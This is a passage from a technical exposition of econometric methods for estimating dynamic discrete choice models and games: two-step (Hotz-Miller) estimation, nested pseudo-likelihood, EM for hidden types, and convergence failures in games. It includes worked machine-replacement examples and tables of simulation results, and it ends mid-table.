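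The second-stage logit was as easy to fit as any other. According to its estimates, a 1 per cent rise in the chance of pregnancy without contraception would reduce the number of couples using none by 0.91 per cent. Correcting the standard errors for noise in the first stage made almost no difference. Hotz and Miller also tested the assumption that children's ages don't matter and rejected it at the 1 per cent level.

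The unconvincing reward came from the next step, a separate, nonlinear problem of recovering the parameters the analysts cared about, such as the value of a child at each age, the cost of raising one and the discount factor. The logit coefficients were complicated mixtures of these parameters. Three versions of the model put the annual discount factor at −0.72, 0.05 and 0.65, each with a standard error larger than the estimate. Either the data were too weak or the model was too badly specified to identify what the couples wanted.

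### Simulated futures

When there is no terminating action and the linear systems are too large, the analyst can simulate instead of solving them. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* describes the procedure. For each observed state and each possible first action, the computer draws the next state from p̂, then an action from π̂, then another state, and so on, adding up the discounted features and shock corrections. The estimator uses these totals in place of x_k and e. The draws don't depend on θ, so the same paths can be used for the whole search. Doubling the number of paths halves the variance due to simulation. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the paths rather than on |S|, and the analyst needs choice probabilities only for states the paths visit.

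The same paper tests the estimator on simulated records from Rust's bus model with β = 0.9, following each path for 50 months. The estimator's second step uses least squares instead of a logit to match the log-odds of replacement in each mileage bin to the simulated difference in value. The table shows averages over 100 artificial data sets in which replacement is expensive.

| Method | Replacement cost, 10,000 bus-months | Operating cost, 10,000 | Replacement cost, 50,000 bus-months | Operating cost, 50,000 |
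|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.00 | 0.090 | 8.00 | 0.090 |
| Maximum likelihood | 8.04 | 0.090 | 8.03 | 0.090 |
| Simulation, raw frequencies | 6.51 | 0.066 | 7.58 | 0.083 |
| Simulation, smoothed frequencies | 7.50 | 0.077 | 7.88 | 0.087 |
| Simulation, true log-odds | 7.97 | 0.087 | 7.99 | 0.089 |

In the last row, the log-odds come from the true replacement probabilities, while the simulated paths still use estimated ones. Nearly all the bias disappears, so the simulated paths can't have caused much of it. It comes mainly from the estimated log-odds of rare events. In this example, an almost new engine has a replacement probability of about 0.0003, and 10,000 observations leave roughly a hundred for each bin. Most low-mileage bins contain no replacements, and the analyst has to drop them because their log-odds are undefined. A bin that happens to contain one replacement stays in,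 at a frequency about thirty times too high, which makes replacing an engine seem cheaper than it is.

Averaging each bin with its neighbours helps here, but it makes the estimate worse in a second set of simulations, where the true replacement cost is 2 and few buses reach high mileage. With 10,000 bus-months, smoothing lowered the estimated operating cost from 0.071 to 0.046, against a true value of 0.09. Discarding the sparse bins raised it to 0.080. The logit in step 4 is less affected by this problem, because it uses the choices instead of their log-odds, and because −π̂ log π̂ goes to zero as π̂ does. Errors in π̂ still affect the discounted totals.

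### Comparing whole policies

A logit needs a finite list of actions, so it doesn't suit a firm deciding how much to invest. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) keeps the first stage and the simulated futures but replaces the logit with inequalities. If a firm behaves optimally, its policy must be worth at least as much to it as any alternative, such as investing slightly more in every state. When the reward is linear in θ, each comparison is a linear inequality in θ, and the analyst has to simulate its coefficients only once.

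The two-state machine gives an easy example. An owner who starts with a new machine and never replaces it will spend 9 discounted periods keeping an old one, and the shocks will average zero, since this owner ignores them. The real owner's policy must be at least as good:

−2.913θ₂ − 3.827θ₁ + 5.470 ≥ −9θ₁, or θ₂ ≤ 1.88 + 1.78θ₁.

The true costs satisfy this inequality, with 3.445 on the left and 5.06 on the right. Other policies give other bounds. The coefficients contain estimation error, so there may be no θ that satisfies every inequality, and the estimator picks the one with the smallest violations. If a range of θ satisfies them all, the analyst can report that range. Bajari and colleagues found that the method worked surprisingly well on small simulated data sets, but they warn that noise from the first stage can bias the second.

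### When the reward is a neural network

Everything so far has relied on θ multiplying features that the analyst chose in advance. With one state variable it is easy to choose enough features to approximate any smooth reward, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A neural network can often manage with far fewer parameters. Its output isn't linear in them, however, so there are no fixed totals F_k to compute. Writing r̄_θ(s) for the reward averaged over actions with weights π̂(a|s), the analyst must solve

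V_θ(s) = r̄_θ(s) + h(s) + β Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s) V_θ(s′)

again for every trial θ. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say that economists generally believe two-step estimators have no such inner problem, and that this is wrong. The inner problem is a single policy valuation where Rust's algorithm needs several, but a network may need thousands of updates.

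The solution is to count visits instead of adding up rewards. An owner who starts with a new machine will spend 3.62 discounted periods with a new machine and 6.38 with an old one. The value of starting with a new machine is therefore 3.62 times the average payoff per period with a new machine, plus 6.38 times the average payoff per period with an old one. This holds for any reward, linear or not, because the visit counts depend only on π̂, p̂ and β.

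In general, suppose the analyst wants Σ_s w(s)V_θ(s) for some fixed weights w. Let λ solve

λ(s) = w(s) + β Σ_s′ P̂(s|s′) λ(s′).

Then Σ_s w(s)V_θ(s) = Σ_s λ(s)[r̄_θ(s) + h(s)]. This is the dual form of the valuation equation, in the linear programming sense. The original form includes θ in the system to be solved, but the dual uses θ only in a weighted sum computed after solving for λ, so the same λ can be used for every θ.

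Each λ works for only one set of weights, but the logit likelihood depends on the future value of every action in every state, so computing it this way would take |S|(|A| − 1) solutions. Oğuz and Bray therefore do not use the likelihood. By the Hotz–Miller inversion, log π̂(a|s) − log π̂(b|s) should equal Q_θ(s,a) − Q_θ(s,b) for every state and pair of actions. They form m random weighted sums of the mismatches, with m slightly larger than the number of parameters, and choose the θ that minimises the sum of their squares. The analyst solves for one λ per weighted sum in advance, in parallel if possible, and can then test a new θ by running the network over the states and summing the results.

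Oğuz and Bray tried this on a simulated grocery store whose manager decides each day how much stock to order. They estimated the cost of holding stock, which they represented with a network of about 90 parameters. With 5,400 states and one standard optimiser, solving for 100 λs took 872 seconds, and each optimisation then took 20 seconds on average. Rust's method and the usual two-step estimator both averaged about five days per optimisation, even though Oğuz and Bray stopped any run that reached seven days. They report that the time between network updates fell from hours to seconds.

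Fast optimisations are valuable because the search for network parameters often ends in a poor local optimum and so has to be repeated from different starting points. In a 540-state version of the store, 80 to 86 per cent of these methods' runs ended with an error at least 1.5 times that of the best comparable run. Oğuz and Bray calculate that an analyst needs about 21 starting points to have a 99 per cent chance of including an adequate one. They used 1,000 in their application to real data, which covers 38 laundry detergents in 67 stores of a Shanghai retailer and has 54,000 states. Solving for the λs took 208.4 minutes and each start added 1.4 minutes, so the thousand starts took only 7.7 times as long as one. The 383 starts that finished within 0.5 per cent of the best score implied similar holding costs, which didn't follow the straight line or parabola that most inventory models assume.

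The benchmarks probably overstate the dual's advantage over ordinary two-step estimation. An analyst can also invert the matrix I − βP̂ once in advance, so that each trial θ needs only a multiplication. Oğuz and Bray reject this as impractical in general because it takes about |S|³ operations. But for 540 states that is about 160 million operations, which take less than a second, and their two-step benchmark still solved the system again for each trial θ. In the 5,400-state comparison, a faster method for solving the ordinary two-step system, which Bray had published in 2019, cut the average run from about five days to just over three. The case for the dual is much stronger at 54,000 states, where the inverse would have 2.9 billion entries.

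With 5,400 states, the best network from the new method explained 97.7 per cent of the variation in the true holding cost, about the same as its rivals. But Oğuz and Bray chose that network by comparing it with the true cost, which nobody can do with real data.

When the reward is linear in its features, the dual brings no meaningful gain because K + 1 solutions were already enough. The random sums also discard information, which makes the estimates noisier than necessary. Oğuz and Bray's second version recovers this information by using the first estimate to compute better weights. In large samples, it is as precise as maximum likelihood with the same transition probabilities, and it takes fewer than 200 additional linear solutions.

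## What does repeating the two steps gain in precision?

The two-step estimator treats the estimated choice probabilities as exact, so errors in the frequencies of rare actions carry over into the fitted reward. The fitted reward implies new choice probabilities, which are usually better than the raw frequencies because a reward with few parameters combines data from all the states. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, proposed replacing the first-step estimates with these probabilities and fitting the reward again, a procedure they called nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL).

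### The algorithm

NPL starts from a policy π₀, normally the first-stage estimate π̂, and keeps the estimated transition probabilities fixed. Each pass k = 1, 2, … has three steps.

1. Value the policy π_{k−1}, by solving for the discounted totals of the features and the taste shocks under that policy.
2. Fit θ_k to the recorded choices with a logit, using those totals as explanatory variables.
3. Compute Q from θ_k and the totals, and let the softmax rule turn it into a new policy π_k.

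The analyst repeats the two steps until the policy stops changing. The first pass is the two-step estimator of the previous section, so stopping there gives a Hotz–Miller estimate. The likelihood in step 2 is only a pseudo-likelihood, because it describes a person who chooses well this month but will follow π_{k−1} from next month on, even if that policy is not optimal for the reward θ_k. This mismatch between policy and reward disappears once the policy stops changing.

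Full inverse planning searches over rewards in an outer loop and, for each reward, improves the policy in an inner loop until it is optimal. NPL swaps the loops, updating the policy in the outer loop and the reward in the inner one. Aguirregabiria and Mira saw little point in solving the planning problem exactly for a reward that is still far from the final estimate, so NPL improves the policy and the reward together, and neither is exact until the end.

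The swap saves time when valuing a policy is slow and estimating the logit is fast. When the reward is linear in its features, each pass needs only one matrix factorisation. In the working-paper version, Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999) ran both algorithms on Rust's bus data with mileage divided into 500 bins. With initial cost estimates of zero, Rust's algorithm took 59 policy iterations and 955 seconds on a Pentium computer, while NPL took 3 iterations and 51 seconds. A better initial guess for the costs reduced Rust's algorithm to about 35 iterations and 553 seconds, and a worse initial policy of random numbers raised NPL to 5 iterations and 80 seconds. Increasing the number of parameters from two to four hardly changed the ratios between the two algorithms' results.

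Either algorithm now solves the bus problem in a fraction of a second. The comparison is still informative about larger problems because the number of policy iterations did not depend on the number of bins, and beyond a few hundred bins, policy iterations took almost all the time. The two algorithms' estimates agreed to twelve significant digits. Aguirregabiria and Mira say this agreement, which they had not set out to prove, prompted the paper.

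### Why small errors in the policy barely matter

The agreement follows from a fact about policy valuation. Suppose the analyst knows the true reward but values a slightly wrong policy, with probabilities q_a where the optimal ones are π(a|s). A person who uses q for one period and the optimal policy afterwards can expect Σ_a q_a [Q(s,a) − log q_a]. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), this equals

V(s) − Σ_a q_a log(q_a / π(a|s)).

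The sum on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the value lost in one period by following q instead of π. It is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise, so its slope at q = π is zero. The value lost by following q for ever is the discounted total of these one-period losses, so its slope at the optimal policy is zero too. Aguirregabiria and Mira call the matrix of these slopes a Jacobian, and economists call the result the zero-Jacobian property. The 1999 proof requires shocks that add to the reward and satisfy conditional independence, but they need not be Gumbel.

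The two-state machine shows how large the effect is. Its true costs are θ₁ = 1.792 for keeping an old machine and θ₂ = 3.445 for a replacement, and its owner replaces 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones. Suppose the analyst misreads the rate for new machines as 5 per cent. At the true costs, valuing this policy gives:

| | Correct policy | Misread policy |
|---|---|---|
| V(new) | −11.423 | −11.481 |
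| V(old) | −12.809 | −12.855 |
| V(old) − V(new) | −1.386 | −1.374 |

Replacing too rarely loses the owner 0.0167 units in each period that the machine is new. An owner who starts with a new machine and follows the misread policy will spend 3.50 discounted periods with a new one, so V(new) falls by 3.50 × 0.0167 = 0.058. Both values fall, and most of the change cancels in their difference. If the analyst had misread the rate as 7.5 per cent, an error half as large, the one-period loss would have been 0.0038, less than a quarter as much.

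One softmax update then removes almost all of the error in the policy. The log-odds of replacing a new machine become −3.445 + 0.9 × 1.374 = −2.209, which gives a replacement rate of 0.099. The replacement rate for an old machine becomes 0.397.

The renewal shortcut has no such protection. It computes V(old) − V(new) as the logarithm of the ratio of the two replacement rates, so halving the estimated rate for new machines changes the answer from log(0.10/0.40) = −1.386 to log(0.05/0.40) = −2.079. With this difference, the softmax rule gives a replacement rate of 0.172 for new machines, so an estimate that was too low produces a prediction that is too high. The shortcut relies on the probability of a single action, whereas policy valuation averages over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, and small errors cancel in that average.

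### Why the limit is maximum likelihood

Write Ψ(θ,π) for the policy that comes from valuing π under the reward θ and then applying the softmax rule. The optimal policy π_θ is the one that this operation leaves unchanged, so π_θ = Ψ(θ,π_θ). If θ changes slightly, π_θ changes for two reasons. The new reward alters the person's choices directly, and it also alters what the person will do later, which feeds back into today's values. Differentiating the equation gives

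dπ_θ/dθ = (I − ∂Ψ/∂π)⁻¹ ∂Ψ/∂θ,

where the inverse matrix represents the feedback. By the zero-Jacobian property ∂Ψ/∂π is zero at π_θ, so the inverse is the identity matrix and only the direct effect remains.

In the machine example, a small increase in θ₂ lowers the log-odds of replacing by 0.787 times the increase, whether we hold the policy fixed or solve the soft Bellman equation again at the new θ₂. With the policy fixed, the figure follows from the previous section, where replacing now raised the discounted number of replacements by 0.787.

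The pseudo-likelihood and the true likelihood therefore have the same slope in θ once the policy has stopped changing. NPL stops at a θ where the slope of the pseudo-likelihood is zero, so the slope of the true likelihood is zero there too. If only one θ has this property, it is the maximum-likelihood estimate. This result depends on NPL converging, which it may not do when people react to one another's choices.

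### When repetition changes the estimate

The misread machine was valued at the true costs, which an analyst doesn't know. If both costs have to be estimated, the error in the misread rate carries through in full to the estimates, whatever the method. With two costs and two frequencies, the model can reproduce any pair of rates, and only θ₁ = 2.54 and θ₂ = 4.82 produce 5 and 40 per cent. The two-step estimator, the renewal shortcut and maximum likelihood all return these costs. The update in step 3 then returns the same 5 and 40 per cent, so a second pass would change nothing. The zero-Jacobian property limits the effect of an error through the values, but the wrong rate is also part of the data that the reward has to fit.

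Repetition can help only if the reward has fewer free parameters than there are frequencies. Suppose the owner's accounts already show that θ₁ is 1.792, so that only θ₂ is unknown. The analyst has observed 100 periods with a new machine, which ended in 5 replacements, and 100 with an old one, which ended in 40. The estimates are then:

| Method | Estimate of θ₂ |
|---|---|
| Renewal shortcut, one pass | 4.22 |
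| Policy valuation, one pass | 3.635 |
| Policy valuation, two passes | 3.641 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.641 |
| True value | 3.445 |

A single pass with policy valuation comes within 0.006 of the maximum likelihood estimate. The renewal shortcut differs from that estimate by 0.58, but a second pass removes all of this error. The maximum likelihood estimate itself differs from the truth by about 0.2, which is less than one standard error. No method can remove this gap, because the sample has fewer replacements than usual (5 in 100 periods).

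All these methods predict the same replacement rates, 8.7 per cent for new machines and 36.3 per cent for old ones. The rates agree because θ₂ shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both states, so the logit can match only the total of 45 replacements, and the known θ₁ determines how they divide between the states. The methods differ in the θ₂ they need to produce those rates. The second pass starts from the predicted rates, which already equal those implied by maximum likelihood, so it reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate exactly. With more states and parameters, reaching that estimate usually takes several passes.

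### Is one pass as precise as maximum likelihood?

Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that, given a consistent first stage, the estimate from every pass, including the first, has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate. But Rawat and Rust write that the two-step estimator is less efficient than Rust's algorithm applied to the same likelihood, because the first-stage probabilities are noisy. To see which is right, we need to know which estimators they are comparing.

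The large-sample argument is short. Suppose there are finitely many states and n observations of each. Errors in the observed frequencies shrink like 1/√n. Policy valuation squares them, so their effect on the values shrinks like 1/n: the average one-period cost of using raw frequencies is about (|A| − 1)/(2n), or 0.005 units for a machine with 100 observations of each state. The sampling error in θ shrinks only like 1/√n, as it would if the analyst knew the policy perfectly, so the contribution of the first stage eventually becomes negligible. (With continuous states the first stage learns more slowly, and the analyst may need a corrected estimating equation.)

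Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with a Fixed Point Constraint*, write the large-sample variance of the first-pass estimate as

Ω⁻¹ + Ω⁻¹ B Σ Bᵀ Ω⁻¹.

Here Ω is the information about θ in one observed choice, Σ is the variance of the first-stage probabilities, and B measures how much errors in those probabilities shift the equations that determine θ. The formula leaves out errors in the transition probabilities. The Jacobian of Ψ is a factor in B and is zero for a single decision-maker, so the second term disappears. *Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2021) proves the same result for people who can act at any moment instead of once a period, and concludes that two-step estimation of such single-agent models loses no efficiency.

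Rawat and Rust's estimator computes the value of the first-stage policy, derives Q from that value and maximises the likelihood of the choices. They present it separately from NPL, but combining their equations shows that it is NPL's first pass, so with finitely many states it can't be less efficient in large samples. Rawat and Rust also explain the zero-Jacobian property and conclude from it that first-stage noise does not affect the NPL estimate asymptotically. Their remark about lower efficiency is correct for finite samples, where the squared errors still matter, and for some other estimators that economists also call two-step.

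The renewal shortcut is one of these. With 10,000 observations of each state and θ₁ known, the standard error of θ₂ is 0.022 for both maximum likelihood and one pass with policy valuation, but 0.036 for the renewal shortcut with an ordinary logit. The ratio stays the same however large the sample, and an analyst using the shortcut would need 2.7 times as much data to match the precision of the other two methods. Hotz and Miller's fertility application used a terminating action in a similar way, so Aguirregabiria and Mira's proof does not cover it.

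Precision also depends on the weights on the estimating equations. Hotz and Miller's general method chooses θ so that certain weighted averages of the prediction errors, observed choices minus predicted probabilities, are zero. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that the first pass of NPL is this method with the optimal weights, those implied by the likelihood. Other weights give a consistent but usually less precise estimate, even with policy valuation. With the renewal shortcut, the likelihood's weights are no longer optimal, because they are not adjusted for the noise that the shortcut lets through. In the machine example, there are two equations for θ₂, one from the new machines and one from the old. Weighting them by −0.46 and 1.46 brings the standard error back down to 0.022. The new-machine equation gets a negative weight because the misread rate shifts both equations' estimates in the same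 direction, but shifts the new-machine estimate further.

Finally, "maximum likelihood" has a restricted meaning in both claims. The log-likelihood of a record is a sum of separate terms for the choices and the transitions, as the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* explains. Aguirregabiria and Mira estimate the transition probabilities from the transitions alone, then hold them fixed while they fit the reward to the choices, and Rawat and Rust do the same in their comparison. Errors in the transition probabilities affect the reward estimate to first order, but they add the same amount to its variance after one pass, after twenty, or with Rust's algorithm. Maximising both terms together could give a more precise estimate than any of these, because Zurcher's choices contain some information about how fast he expected the mileage to rise. The 1999 paper points out that Rust had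 already described a third stage that recovers this information.

### How many passes are enough?

Large-sample results don't show how large a sample has to be. In their 1999 paper, Aguirregabiria and Mira investigated this with simulated bus records. They used a version of Rust's model with 200 mileage bins, β = 0.9999, a replacement cost of 10.47 and an operating cost of 0.58, and drew 500 artificial data sets at each of three sample sizes. Each observation was an independent draw of a mileage, from its long-run distribution, and of the manager's choice at that mileage. In the first stage, they smoothed the replacement frequencies across neighbouring mileages. The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of the true cost.

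| Observations | Cost | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Replacement | 14.1 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 2,500 | Operating | 23.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| 5,000 | Replacement | 9.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | Operating | 17.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | Replacement | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | Operating | 13.5 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

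The second pass removes between 93 and 99 per cent of the excess error of the first. It can reduce error more than doubling the data would, as two passes on 5,000 observations gave smaller errors than one pass on 10,000. Reaching the maximum-likelihood estimate took between five and six passes on average, but the later passes changed the estimates little.

Aguirregabiria and Mira explain this by the information each pass adds. The first pass values a policy estimated directly from the data. The second values a policy that also reflects the assumed form of the reward and the assumed distribution of the shocks, which adds a great deal of information if those assumptions are right. Later passes only make the policy more nearly consistent with itself. Kasahara and Shimotsu's analysis of convergence is consistent with this explanation. When the Jacobian is zero, the distance from the final policy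 after each pass is of the order of the previous distance multiplied by the larger of 1/√n and the previous distance. A policy that is already close therefore gets much closer in one pass. In these experiments, however, the simulated managers followed the model, so its assumptions could only improve the estimates.

In theory, the errors after one pass are close to those of maximum likelihood when the sample is large enough. The samples in the table are still too small for this. The ratio of the two errors for the operating cost is 1.3 at 2,500 observations and 1.5 at both 5,000 and 10,000. A likely reason is that 10,000 observations leave an average of only 50 per bin, and that smoothing the frequencies adds an error that shrinks more slowly than sampling noise. An analyst who relied on the equivalence proof and stopped after one pass would have lost a third or more in accuracy on a sample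 that is large by the standards of most surveys.

Kasahara and Shimotsu warn that two-step estimators can have substantial bias in finite samples when the first stage is poor. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's experiments, though, most of the error was random variation between samples. For one pass on 10,000 observations, they report a standard deviation of 1.056 and an average absolute error of 0.835 for the replacement cost. The average absolute error is therefore 0.79 times the standard deviation, close to the 0.80 expected if the estimates were normally distributed around the true value. The simulation estimator in the previous section was much more biased at the same sample size, but it fitted the log-odds of raw frequencies, and its simulated managers had a different discount factor.

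In a fourth experiment, with 5,000 observations, Aguirregabiria and Mira replaced the estimated first-stage probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. After one pass, the average error was 30 per cent for the replacement cost and 724 per cent for the operating cost. Nearly all of the error in the operating cost was bias, since the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.57 and an average error of 4.20. After two passes the errors fell to 7.6 and 13.1 per cent, and after three they were 7.5 and 11.5 per cent, almost the same as for maximum likelihood.

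The equivalence proof doesn't apply here, because random numbers are not a consistent first-stage estimate. The example of the machine with a known θ₁ may explain why the second pass still works so well. Whatever policy the analyst starts from, the first logit has to match the 45 recorded replacements, so it predicts rates of 8.7 and 36.3 per cent even if the resulting θ₂ is absurd. The update keeps those rates and discards that θ₂. In the bus model the match is only approximate, but the policy used in the second pass has still been fitted to real choices, even when the starting policy was unrelated to them.

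## What changes when people differ in hidden ways or react to one another?

Zurcher was one manager with one set of costs, but most records combine the choices of many people. An analyst who just counts those choices treats everyone as if they had the same policy. If their rewards differ in ways the analyst doesn't observe, the first stage produces an average policy that may describe none of them.

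### Two kinds of owner

Suppose a record covers equal numbers of two kinds of machine owner, both with a discount factor of 0.9 as before. Wear doesn't affect either kind's payoff (θ₁ = 0), so they don't care whether a machine is new or old. Replacement costs frequent replacers 0.405 units and infrequent replacers 2.197, and the softmax rule gives replacement rates of 40 and 10 per cent in both states. A machine is new only in the period after a replacement, so frequent replacers have a new machine 40 per cent of the time and infrequent replacers 10 per cent. Frequent replacers therefore own 80 per cent of the new machines in the record but 40 per cent of the old ones.

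| | Frequent replacers | Infrequent replacers | Pooled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement rate, new machines | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Replacement rate, old machines | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Cost of wear, θ₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Cost of replacement, θ₂ | 0.405 | 2.197 | 0.27 |

In the pooled record, owners seem to replace new machines more readily than old ones, although no individual owner does. The model can fit this pattern only with a negative cost of wear, as though machines improved with age. The inferred replacement cost is lower than the true cost for either kind of owner, so it isn't an average of the two. A longer record would make the analyst more confident in these figures without correcting them.

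In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) explain why such mistakes matter for policy. People may repeat a choice because they differ in lasting ways or because past choices affect present ones, and a temporary intervention has lasting effects only if past choices matter. Suppose a one-month subsidy persuades some owners of old machines to replace them. The pooled model predicts that these owners will have a replacement rate of 34 per cent next month instead of 22, but each owner will return to their usual rate of 40 or 10 per cent.

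### Sorting people by their records

An analyst who can follow the same people over time can separate the types, because people who replace often continue to do so. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007) adapted the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm to this problem in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, a working paper that led to a 2011 article. Statisticians use EM when each observation has a label they can't see, which here is the person's type.

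1. Choose the number of types. Guess each type's share of the population, its reward parameters and its choice probabilities in every state.
2. For each person, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each type given the person's whole record.
3. Recompute each type's choice frequencies, weighting every person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that type.
4. Use these frequencies to compute the future terms, then fit the reward parameters with a logit that has the same weights. Set each type's share to its average probability across people.
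5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

For example, suppose the analyst's current estimates are replacement rates of 40 and 10 per cent and equal shares of the two types. The probability that an owner would produce a given record with three replacements in ten periods is 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ = 0.00179 for a frequent replacer and 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ = 0.00048 for an infrequent one. An owner with that record is therefore a frequent replacer with probability 0.79, and step 3 counts the owner's choices with weight 0.79 towards the frequent type and 0.21 towards the infrequent type. For an owner who replaced only once, the probability of being a frequent replacer is 0.09. The state in which a record begins is also evidence of the owner's type, because a frequent replacer is four times as likely to start with a new machine. Chen and colleagues include this starting state in the likelihood.

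The initial guesses for the types have to differ. If they are identical, every record is equally likely under both types, so the weights never change and the types never separate. EM can also stop at a local maximum, so analysts usually try several starting points.

Arcidiacono and Miller also describe a version that replaces step 3 with the choice probabilities implied by the fitted reward, as NPL does. They tested both versions on simulated teenagers who decide whether to stay in school and whether to use drugs, and learn how much they enjoy drugs only by trying them. Both versions gave estimates similar to those of full maximum likelihood, with little loss of precision. In a second simulation, firms entered and left markets where the hidden level of demand changed over time. The method estimated even the transition probabilities of hidden demand precisely, with little extra computation.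 In both simulations, Arcidiacono and Miller fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data, with the right number of types.

Hidden types multiply the computation because the procedure must value each type's policy on every pass. Chen and colleagues reduce this work by stopping the linear solver after q steps and starting the next pass from where it stopped. If the reward is linear in its features, the linear system doesn't contain θ, and they prove that the final estimate is the same for every q. The procedure stops only when another q steps would leave the solver's answer unchanged, at which point the answer is the exact solution. But if q is too small, the procedure may never reach that point. In simulations with a single decision-maker, early stopping cut the run time by 7 to 26 per cent.

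Chen and colleagues applied the method to household purchases of cola, with up to ten hidden types in each of three income groups. The run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of types, and a ten-type model took about 4.8 minutes. Leaving out hidden types made the estimated response of demand to a product's own price up to 85 per cent weaker than in the ten-type model, and the estimated compensation households would need for a soda tax up to 90 per cent lower. The true values are unknown, so the comparison shows how sensitive the estimates are to hidden types but not whether ten types are enough.

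### When people react to one another

In everything so far, one person's choices have had no effect on anybody else. Firms that compete for customers are different, because the profit from entering a market depends on who else enters. Economists model this as a dynamic game in which each firm sees its own taste shocks but not its rivals', and so has to rely on their choice probabilities. Firm i's expected reward from action a_i is

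r_i(s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) r_i(s,a_i,a_−i),

where a_−i stands for the rivals' actions and the sum runs over all their combinations. The firm averages the transition probabilities in the same way. A set of policies in which every firm's policy is optimal given the others is called a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The two-step estimator extends easily to games. The analyst estimates every firm's policy from the record, treats the rivals' policies as part of each firm's environment, and fits a logit as before. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) extended NPL to games by repeating these steps.

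However, the zero-Jacobian property holds only for a firm's own policy, because that policy maximizes the firm's value. Rivals maximize their own values instead, so an error in a rival's policy changes the firm's value, and its best response, in proportion to the error. The second term of the large-sample variance from the previous section, Ω⁻¹ + Ω⁻¹BΣBᵀΩ⁻¹, therefore no longer disappears, and a single pass is generally less precise than maximum likelihood, however large the sample. Repeating the pass can make the estimate more precise, but only if the repetitions converge to the right answer.

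### A game in which repetition fails

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, a comment on the paper of the same name, constructed a simple game in which it doesn't. Two firms decide each period whether to be active. A firm's private benefit from being active is, almost exactly, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its payoff changes by θ, a negative number, if the other firm is active too. A firm whose rival is active with probability π₂ is therefore active itself with probability

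π₁ = 1 + θπ₂,

and the same holds with the firms exchanged. If θ = −2, both firms are active a third of the time in equilibrium.

Suppose the record shows one firm active in 33 per cent of periods and the other in 34 per cent. Applying Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's updating formula gives:

| Pass | Estimate of θ | Firm 1 active | Firm 2 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | – | 33.0% | 34.0% |
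| 1 | −1.98 | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| 3 | −1.97 | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| 5 | −1.78 | 24.7% | 51.1% |
| 7 | −1.25 | 21.6% | 71.6% |
| 10 | −1.01 | 21.0% | 78.6% |

The first pass gives a nearly correct estimate, but later passes make it worse. The update lowers firm 1's probability of being active because firm 2 seems slightly more active, and raises firm 2's because firm 1 seems slightly less active. The gap roughly doubles on each of the first few passes and stops growing when the estimate of θ reaches −1, where any two probabilities that add up to one are consistent with each other. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler prove that as the record grows, the probability that the estimate ends at −1 approaches one for every true θ between −1 and −10.

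An analyst could catch the error here by noticing that the fitted model has firm 2 active 79 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in the record. This mismatch would be harder to notice in a model with hundreds of states. Trying other starting points wouldn't help much, because almost all of them lead to the same wrong θ, which makes the answer look reliable. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler had earlier found that NPL converged to a wrong value in three of five equilibria in a more realistic entry game.

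### When does repetition converge?

Kasahara and Shimotsu derived a condition for convergence from a nearby starting point. Let Ψ(θ,π) again be the policy that NPL's update produces from θ and π, now for all firms together. Let Ψ_θ and Ψ_π be its slopes at the true values. If π̂ is the policy of the estimator that NPL is meant to reach, then close to it

π_k − π̂ ≈ MΨ_π (π_{k−1} − π̂), where M = I − Ψ_θ(Ψ_θᵀΔΨ_θ)⁻¹Ψ_θᵀΔ.

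The matrix Δ contains weights that depend on how often each state and action occurs. Ψ_π describes how an error in the policies passes through an update if θ stays fixed. M removes the part of the resulting error that looks like a change in θ, because refitting θ absorbs it. NPL converges if

ρ(MΨ_π) < 1,

where ρ, the spectral radius, is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. In words, every kind of error that refitting θ can't absorb has to shrink in the long run. If ρ is above 1, some errors grow, and NPL moves away from the estimator from almost every starting point nearby. For a single decision-maker Ψ_π is zero, so convergence is fast.

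In the two-firm game, an error that raises both firms' probabilities equally has the same effect as a change in θ, so refitting θ removes it. Refitting does not remove an error that raises one firm's probability and lowers the other's, and each pass multiplies that error by −θ. NPL therefore converges if θ is between −1 and 0, when the firms respond only weakly to each other, and diverges if θ is −2.

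Kasahara and Shimotsu also simulated an entry game with three firms. The spectral radius was 0.59 when the parameter for the strength of competition was 2, and 1.18 when it was 4. With the stronger competition, each pass overcorrected the one before, and the estimates tended towards alternating between two answers. Kasahara and Shimotsu also mention a real case of cycling, in Allan Collard-Wexler's 2006 study of the ready-mix concrete industry.

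Damping is a remedy for overcorrection that takes little computation. It makes each new policy a mixture of the update and the previous policy. The table shows the root mean squared error of the competition parameter estimates when the true value is 4.

| Observations | One pass | 50 passes | 50 damped passes |
|---|---|---|---|
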